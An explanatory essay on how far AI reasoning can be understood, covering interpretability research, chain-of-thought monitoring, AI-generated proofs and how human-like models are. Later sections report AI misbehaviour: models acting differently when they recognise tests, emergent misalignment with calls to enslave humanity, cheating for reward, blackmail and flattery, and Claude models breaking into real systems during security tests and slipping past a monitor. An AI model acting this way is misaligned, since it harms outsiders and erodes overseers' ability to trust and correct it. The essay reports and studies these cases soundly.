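Such an experiment would need an AI whose reasoning scientists can follow. Some people who call AI an alien mind mean that no human could ever understand its thinking, while others mean only that nobody has understood it yet. What researchers have found inside models so far is often strange but not beyond human understanding, although people may never be able to find out some things about a model.

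### Seeing, interpreting, predicting and checking

Engineers can see every weight in a language model, but they don't know what most of the weights do. Reading all of GPT-3's weights at one per second would take about 5,500 years, and the reader still wouldn't know. Even a small network can be hard to understand. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of a roundworm with 302 neurons, and they are still working out how those neurons produce the worm's behaviour.

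Interpretability researchers try to find out what the parts of a model represent. They might look for the pattern of activity that corresponds to Texas, or to a number that ends in 6, and then work out how the model uses that pattern.

People can also predict what a system will do without knowing anything about its parts. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, apparently without knowing that the earth's shadow causes them. Their method worked because eclipses repeat in a regular pattern. Developers who test a model also rely on its past behaviour, but people keep giving it new tasks. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and pieces of words, which allows roughly 10^94 different prompts of only 20 pieces, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. No set of tests could cover more than a tiny fraction of these prompts.

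Finally, people can check an answer without knowing how anyone found it. If a machine gives 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633, people can multiply them to confirm it, even if the machine guessed or has terrible intentions.

Whether anyone understands AI depends on what "understand" means. People can see all the numbers in a model, interpret a few of its parts, predict much of its everyday behaviour, and check its answers in some subjects but not others.

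### How Claude adds two numbers

In March 2025 Anthropic published a detailed study of how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces short answers to questions such as 36 + 59.

A single unit inside the model usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so the researchers could not just study the units one at a time. They trained a second, simpler network to imitate part of Claude's computation using "features", patterns that each tend to respond to something a person can recognise. The second network had 30 million features, but few of them were active at once. The researchers then traced how the active features strengthened or weakened one another between the question and the answer.

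They found that Claude does two calculations at the same time. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Claude then combines the results to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be quite inaccurate without making the answer wrong, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart.

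When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, and Claude had presumably read many descriptions of it, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it. It had learned to add and to explain addition as separate skills. People also give confident explanations of choices they never made, as the Swedish volunteers did with the switched photographs.

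A diagram of features could be plausible but wrong, so the researchers tested their diagrams by interfering with the model. In another example, they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it appeared to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the pattern for Texas with the pattern for California, Claude answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the pattern represented the state and that Claude used it to find the capital.

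### How much of a model such methods explain

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of a model's computation that people can explain. Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. In the same project, researchers replaced parts of a smaller model with a network that imitated them, and the result chose the same next word as the original model about half the time.

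The method also leaves out how a model selects which earlier words to use, which is often the interesting part. A person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model even in 2025, and companies now run agents that work for hours and produce far more text than anyone could study at that speed.

Partial knowledge of a model's reasoning can still be useful. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found patterns inside the model that represented the idea of being in a test or an artificial situation. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model behaved somewhat worse. The model therefore behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests, which the researchers could not have learned from its answers alone.

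Some researchers have since lowered their aims. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on narrower problems where they could measure whether their methods helped. In 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still wrote, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

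### Strange methods that people came to understand

If machine reasoning were inconceivable in principle, nobody should be able to give a full account of even a small trained network that had found its own way of working. Nanda and other researchers gave such an account in 2023. They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 and 50 gave 37. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to combine the angles with an identity that many people meet at school:

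cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

It did this on several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently around each, and picked the answer that fit all of them. Nobody had taught it trigonometry. Few people would add this way, but anyone who knows the trigonometric identity can follow the method.

People can sometimes learn a machine's concepts as well. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that rarely appear in human games, and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts. This shows that such learning is possible, but four players are too few to show how well it works in general.

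Some of a model's reasoning may also remain unreadable. A method for adding two numbers is short, but a model's knowledge of how embarrassed people behave may consist of a million small regularities that no summary could replace. People might understand each one but never be able to hold them all in mind. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe, the maker of some simple kinds of network can hide behaviour in them that nobody could find in any practical amount of time, even with a copy of every weight. The theorem is about deliberate sabotage and does not show that ordinary training hides anything so well. But it does imply, under the same assumption, that people cannot always discover what a network will do in practice, even when they can see all of it.

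### Chains of thought

Reading a model's reasoning in English would be much quicker than tracing it through millions of features. Claude's inaccurate account of how it did addition is a reason to doubt what models write about their reasoning, but Claude gave that account after it had the answer. A model writes a chain of thought before the answer and uses it to get there.

A language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers of calculation, 96 in GPT-3, before it produces the next piece. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) adds that models have trouble keeping information out of this text even when told to. He thinks researchers got lucky, because models could have done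 their long reasoning in strings of numbers that nobody can read.

Training also affects how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Pachocki explains that OpenAI rewards a model for the result of its reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in what it writes. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look better. If customers had seen every ugly or foolish thought, the company might have felt obliged to train the model to have more presentable ones, and its researchers would have learned less from the text.

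OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can work far better for detecting misbehaviour than watching only what the model does and says. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several rival companies, calls such monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but warns that it will miss some misbehaviour.

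In 2025, Anthropic tested how fully models write out their reasoning by slipping hints into exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These figures are low, but using a hint takes no long calculation, so the models didn't need to write it down. A chain of thought should reveal more about a plan that is too complicated for a model to work out without writing it down.

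In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought was progressively diminishing, and gave three reasons. Better pre-training has made models much smarter when they write out no reasoning, so more of their thinking is unwritten. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning process and at manipulating it. Finally, an agent's reasoning is now mixed with messages to people, commands to tools and exchanges with other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate them from the reasoning that developers wanted to leave unsupervised. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reports related problems.

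Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable. He hopes to combine chains of thought with monitors that have direct access to activity inside the network. He also expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring. For now, reading the network's internal activity works on short prompts and takes hours, while reading chains of thought is fast but becoming less dependable.

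### Proofs that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, people can rely on a machine's answer without reading its reasoning. They use Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check whether each step follows from the ones before. The check is mechanical and works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

The most striking example of 2026 for computer scientists concerns 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A proposed choice is easy to check, but with n variables there are 2^n choices to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some constant c greater than zero, every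 method of solving 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(cn) steps. A better method could then reduce the exponent only by a fixed proportion. Researchers built hundreds of results on this hypothesis.

On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation by one of its internal models, and Anthropic released its own within hours. OpenAI's method takes roughly 2 to the power of

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the hypothesis that it could not is false. But it shrinks so slowly that nobody will solve practical problems this way. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring constant factors, the fraction is 1 when there are 65,536 variables, so the method saves nothing. It falls to one half only when n reaches 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

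OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote in a Computational Complexity post, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best possible result. Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the argument to start with O'Donnell's.

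Proofs in Lean still require some human judgement. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider, quoted in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), pointed out that people have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the claim in the paper. OpenAI's Lean proof, for example, gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper does. That bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but someone had to read both versions to know that. Comparing two statements is still far easier than following a long proof.

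A computer-checked proof can be almost useless as an explanation. Fortnow says neither he nor his fellow blogger Bill Gasarch has read the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take more than twenty years of full-time work. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an AI proof that went beyond his 2016 theorem. He presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version, but he needed time to digest it and found OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

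### From alien craziness to a two-hour talk

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reported that almost no human yet understood any of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns sets of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns. The conjecture is that even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is as hard as 3-SAT, an extremely hard problem.

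Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release, she told him that the paper read like something written by a person on psychedelics. It relied on a new code, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, which she called "some alien craziness". She then spent weeks on it with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and with help from GPT-6 Astra. By the end of the month she had given two talks on the proof and was preparing a two-hour version. She now described the code as "Hadamard with a noise test". Researchers in her field have used the Hadamard code for decades.

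Moshkovitz's is a rare case in which an expert called a piece of machine reasoning alien and then learned to explain it. Her progress does not show that people can understand everything machines produce, because she knew the subject as well as almost anyone and hers was one proof among hundreds.

Terence Tao did something similar with the Jacobian conjecture in July. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Suppose that such a rule never sends two nearby inputs to the same output. The conjecture said that the rule could then always be run backwards, so that each output came from a single input. A mathematician using Anthropic's model Fable found a rule with three inputs for which this fails. As Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, shows, it sends three different inputs to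 the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). One part of the rule is

2x − 3x²y − x³z

and one of the three inputs is x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2. That part therefore gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is 0, as it should. The rest of the check is longer but no harder.

The check doesn't explain why such a rule should exist. Tao calculates that 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out, whereas a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 to adjust. Presented this way, he writes, it looks like a massive miracle. Other mathematicians later explained it in geometric terms, and Tao rewrote their explanation to leave as few miracles as he could, though some remarkable coincidences remain. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says that the discovery "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a lot of polynomials, which machines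 can check more easily than people can. But Tao thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find this one, and the later explanation showed that there was something to understand.

### What mathematicians lose when they only check

In 1985 Fortnow, then a new graduate student, spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step, which is more or less what the proof-checking program Lean does. When he began presenting the proof, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. Fortnow recalls that he "had nothing" to offer.

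Impagliazzo would rather a person had refuted his hypothesis. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he said that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led to the solution, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution. The closest substitute he could suggest was access to the model.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. AI companies can now produce solutions so quickly that nobody has time to isolate the new ideas or connect them to earlier work. The medallists feared that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy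 the conditions in which new ideas develop.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that these objections will seem unconvincing in time because standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades, fills thousands of pages and is too much for any one of them to fully absorb. Nguyen wrote that interpreting what an AI produces may take many people, and that this is not necessarily a fault.

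Nguyen is right that mathematicians were relying on proofs too large for one mind long before AI. But the medallists' complaint is mostly about pace and about who does the explaining, which his reply doesn't address. So far people have kept up in some important cases. Within weeks of the refutation, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed how to rebuild many of the results that had depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, using an older assumption that the new algorithm doesn't contradict. This assumption rules out any method that takes about 2^(n^c) steps, where c is a fixed power below 1. With c = 0.9 and 1,000 variables, such a method would cut the exponent from 1,000 to about 500, a far greater reduction than the AI's algorithm offers.

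### Why motives have no proof checker

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians can state the claim exactly, agree on the rules of inference, and write down everything that bears on the claim's truth. A sentence such as "this AI will not try to take power" has none of these advantages. Nobody has precisely defined some of its words, and its truth depends on how the AI would act in situations that have not arisen. Aaronson, who teaches a course on the theory of alignment, notes that the field has no textbook and no core of important theorems that everyone accepts.

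A valid proof holds whatever its author wanted, so mathematicians can use an AI's proof without trusting the AI. They can't treat its advice this way. If an AI recommends building a new vaccine factory, people can check its sums and its chemistry, but they may also need to know whether it left something out, and why. Its past good advice can't settle that, because an AI seeking approval could have given the same advice as an honest one.

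An AI's judgement is hard to check even when its motives are good. Suppose an AI recommends closing a rural hospital to pay for better care in the nearest city. Doctors could compare death rates ten years later, but they couldn't see what would have happened if the hospital had stayed open. They might also disagree about how many extra hours of travel a slightly better operation is worth. Companies use other AI systems as judges in training, but their verdicts would only be another opinion, and people cannot fully read those systems' reasoning either.

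Engineers have proved that small networks behave in certain ways when they could state the desired behaviour in numbers. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 internal units and took five numbers as input, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers proved that certain networks would never recommend a particular turn when the other aircraft was within a specified range of positions. Such a proof covers every case in the range, which testing cannot do. But GPT-3 has more than ten million times as many weights as one of these networks, and nobody knows how to define deception in terms of numerical ranges like these.

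David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version in 2024, in which an AI would submit its plans with a proof that they were safe. People could then use a very capable system without having to understand its reasoning. The proof would need a mathematical model of how the plan affects the world and a specification of which effects count as harm. This could work well for a power grid or a piece of software, where engineers already have good models and can define failure. For a plan to reform a country's schools, people would have to agree on what counts as harm before a computer could check the proof.

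## How far current AI systems differ from people

Nobody can prove an AI's motives, so people have to judge it partly by what kind of thing it seems to be. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes three common pictures of an AI assistant: a rigid pattern-matching program, an alien creature whose goals and thoughts people cannot understand, and something like a digital human. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, find its Claude models "shockingly human-like". How well "alien" fits seems to depend on whether one looks at a model's concepts, character, mistakes or conduct.

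### How models and people group things

Psychologists show people three objects and ask which is the odd one out to learn how they organise the world. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Most people would probably pick the flamingo, because the other two are man-made, but someone thinking about what a person can wear might pick the suit. Researchers need a very large number of answers to work out which qualities matter to whoever is choosing.

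According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, made by people and by two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. For the people and for each model, the researchers worked out 66 qualities that could account for the choices. People could easily name many of the models' qualities, such as "animal-related", and the models arranged the objects much as people did. The models' arrangement also resembled activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces and places.

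The concepts inside AI models only partly match people's. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes an attempt to predict people's choices from the concepts inside Meta's LLaMA3-70B. A random guess would be right a third of the time. Because people often disagree with one another, even an ideal prediction would be right only about 68% of the time, and the model's predictions fell short of that. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), models sorted 1,049 items into categories broadly like ours but poorly reflected which members people consider typical. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is, for instance. For most of the models, the correlation with such judgments was below 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

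Models' concepts can also shift depending on the question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's concepts kept much the same structure however researchers asked about them, while an older model's did not. The model's answers about objects' features accounted for 89% of the variation in how far apart people's feature lists placed the objects. When the model instead rated how similar pairs of objects were, the figure fell to 32%.

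These studies count against the idea that a machine's thoughts must be inconceivable to us, though the models are all old by now and we would expect systems trained on human writing to pick up human categories. A machine can also share our concept of honesty without caring about honesty, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out.

### A character drawn from human writing

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to a novelist. If a story has Linda asking her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, continuing the story well requires working out what each of them knows and wants. Pre-training on millions of such documents teaches the model to simulate an enormous range of characters. According to the persona selection model, later training mostly refines one of them, a helpful character called the Assistant, and this is the character people talk to when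 they use Claude or ChatGPT. Marks and colleagues think people can discuss what the Assistant wants in the same way that they can discuss what Hamlet wants without believing that the printed page wants anything.

If the Assistant is a character assembled from human ones, that would explain some odd behaviour. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a small vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Presumably nobody trained it to say this. There is also evidence from inside models, where Lu and colleagues found a pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The pattern already exists before the later training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human beings.

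Some of the characters a model can draw on are fictional machines. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they consider it extremely implausible that training had rewarded such a goal. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Stories about alien machine minds may therefore contribute to AI systems behaving like the machines in those stories.

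Other evidence fits the theory less well. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message written in a user's voice, in which the user tossed a coin to decide whether to pose a harmless problem about dice or ask for help with a mass poisoning. Claude wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. In variations on this test, the model before its later training usually gave each result about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text in the user's voice.

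A model's written reasoning can also stop resembling anything a human character would write. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith read out a chain of thought from an OpenAI study in which a model considered whether to cheat. The reasoning repeatedly included phrases such as "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade". Carlsmith thought it reasonable to get a slight impression of an alien mind that might betray you, though he was unsure how to interpret the text.

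Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant character explains everything a model does. Programs have learned to play superhuman chess by trial and error, without any human games to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from human characters. As companies do more of this kind of training, models may become less like characters. For example, a model rewarded for keeping people talking might learn to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters wants to prolong the conversation. Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory predicting behaviour less well during 2025, when such training grew a great deal, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

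### How one bad habit spread

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model a small set of questions they had selected, all unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions, and the effect was weaker in some other models. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

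According to the persona selection model, training a model on code with deliberately hidden flaws makes it more likely to play a malicious character, because someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. Wang and colleagues found support for this inside retrained versions of GPT-4o. One pattern of activity was stronger in the versions that misbehaved, and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. The same explanation can apply to harmless habits. A model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

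If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model does not become hostile more generally, although the code is essentially the same. Marks and colleagues compare the model to a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

The comparison with children works less well for the original result. A programmer who earned bonuses for hiding flaws might become more dishonest at work, but he would probably not start calling for the enslavement of humanity. But readers of a novel revise their whole opinion of a character after one nasty act. Emergent misalignment looks more like how people judge someone else than how they themselves change. It is also a clear case of Pachocki's worry about generalisation, since the model generalised far beyond what its training covered.

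### Failing questions that people find easy

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. The same five models passed only 86% of families on average.

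Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of question families, each of which required 16 correct answers. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978 to the 16th power). Its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families, about ten of the 136. These seem to be lasting weak spots more than occasional slips, although the top models could solve every family at least once in four tries.

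Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that errors in perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. Mistakes about position, direction or path in a picture made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

The exam exaggerates how strange the models are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong and the failure would look absurd. It shows that such weak spots exist, but not how often people would run into them. Faisal reports that the human raters got 90.8% right on a single try, which is worse than the best models. People have weak spots too: in a 1999 experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla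 suit walking through the game.

The combination of strengths and weaknesses in current AI systems seems alien. Any person who could refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis could also count coffee mugs, so people reasonably infer from someone's skill at hard tasks that they can do easy ones. That inference is unreliable for AI. A hospital that saw a model reason well about a rare disease might wrongly trust it to tell left from right on a scan.

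### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Models often write as though they had emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 when emotions are relevant. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on each story, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left a pattern characteristic of each emotion, such as sadness or desperation.

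These patterns responded to the meaning of a message, not just to emotional words. The sadness pattern became active when a user wrote that his dog had died that morning, though he never said he was sad. When the researchers raised only the number of milligrams in a message about taking a painkiller for back pain, the patterns changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the patterns affected Claude's choices. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Formatting data into tables scored 1374, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Next they strengthened one pattern while the model was processing half of the activities. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and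 strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered them by 303. If Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" pattern strengthened and 15% with the "hostile" one. Changing the patterns also affected how often Claude used blackmail in tests, cheated to get a reward or flattered people.

The researchers call these states functional emotions and stress that they don't show that Claude feels anything. The patterns represent the idea of an emotion wherever it matters to the text, including when the emotion belongs to a user or a character in a story. They don't continuously track Claude's own state, although the model can keep track of it by looking back at earlier text. A novelist can know how grief would change a widow's decisions, and write them accordingly, without grieving. Showing that Claude feels would require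 a reason to think that this kind of processing involves experience, an idea Hinton would accept much more readily than Di Paolo. When Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in May 2024, their median estimate of the chance that any AI system had subjective experience was 1%, compared with 5% among the public.

Functional emotions lead Claude to act as a person with the same emotion might, which is not always an improvement. Damasio hopes that feeling would restrain a machine, and compassion can stop a person from doing harm, but desperation can make an otherwise decent person steal. Marks and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Dreksler's respondents disagreed on whether an AI with subjective experience would treat people more morally. The Claude results suggest that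 the answer would depend on which emotions the AI had and when.

Training a model to show no emotion may not help. Marks and colleagues warn that the model could learn to play a character who hides its emotions, and who may hide other things too. It might be safer to leave the emotions visible and monitor for the pattern associated with desperation.

### Four break-ins during security tests

In 2026 Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve hidden information. It was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked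 from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After a longer investigation, published in September, it blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real only about 1% of the time. Stronger hints made it more likely to write that its target might be real but hardly changed what it did. In most cases it stopped only when the researchers inserted an unmistakable statement that it was on the public internet.

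Much of this is familiar from human behaviour. People committed to a plan often explain away signs that it is going wrong. In 1967 the captain of the oil tanker Torrey Canyon, hurrying to catch a high tide, kept to a risky short cut past the Isles of Scilly and ran onto a reef. Mythos 5 showed a similar tendency to carry on. When researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. If it had already taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time.

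An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. Hardly anyone would believe that about an exam, though the mistake is more natural for a system that has spent much of its training in artificial exercises. Mythos 5 worked for so long that its software twice had to condense the record of what it had done. Late in the incident, it almost never acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems when researchers asked. Just after the second condensation, it did so in about 40% of its answers, whereas shortening a person's notes would not usually change their view of what is real.

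Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence of the break-ins, no coordination with other AIs and no goals beyond the assigned task. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when researchers told it that its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic calls this effect small, but it suggests that the model was somewhat less open with the people overseeing it. The model's reasoning would also have gotten past one of the company's newer monitors, which accepted that the setting was simulated, even though the model evidently wasn't trying to deceive the monitor.

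These are a company's conclusions about its own products. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate the four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separately describes another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

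In the four incidents, the models were pursuing the goal their testers had set, which gives little support to the idea of a machine with bizarre goals of its own. The incidents fit Pachocki's distinction between goal alignment and value alignment much better, because the models worked hard at the task without showing enough concern for outsiders whom the testers obviously did not want to harm. Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time, a large improvement but still a rate that would be alarming in an employee.

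### Whether likeness would reassure

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, rather than from unpredictable alien drives. If they are right, inspectors will know what to look for, and the many existing writings about ambition and resentment will help them find these traits inside a model. But inspectors could still miss them. Bernard Madoff had a human mind, and he still defrauded his investors for decades while American regulators examined his firm several times.

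Human likeness might even make deception easier, because people trust what they think they understand. It would not solve the problem of power either. In his talk, Carlsmith asked his audience how they would feel about a human dictator of the universe, and answered "Not great." He observed that people do not let others shut them down and do not like being brainwashed, yet most live together without trying to kill everyone. People live together this way while they are roughly equal in strength and need one another. A human-like character running as a million tireless copies would have human faults, but it would not be roughly equal to people in strength or need them.

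Some traits that would make an AI safer are not very human. Marks and colleagues want developers to write new kinds of characters into the training data, because few characters in existing stories are comfortable with being switched off, being altered or having no lasting memory. Almost any person would fight having their values replaced with someone else's, but people who want to be able to correct an AI's mistakes hope that it won't.
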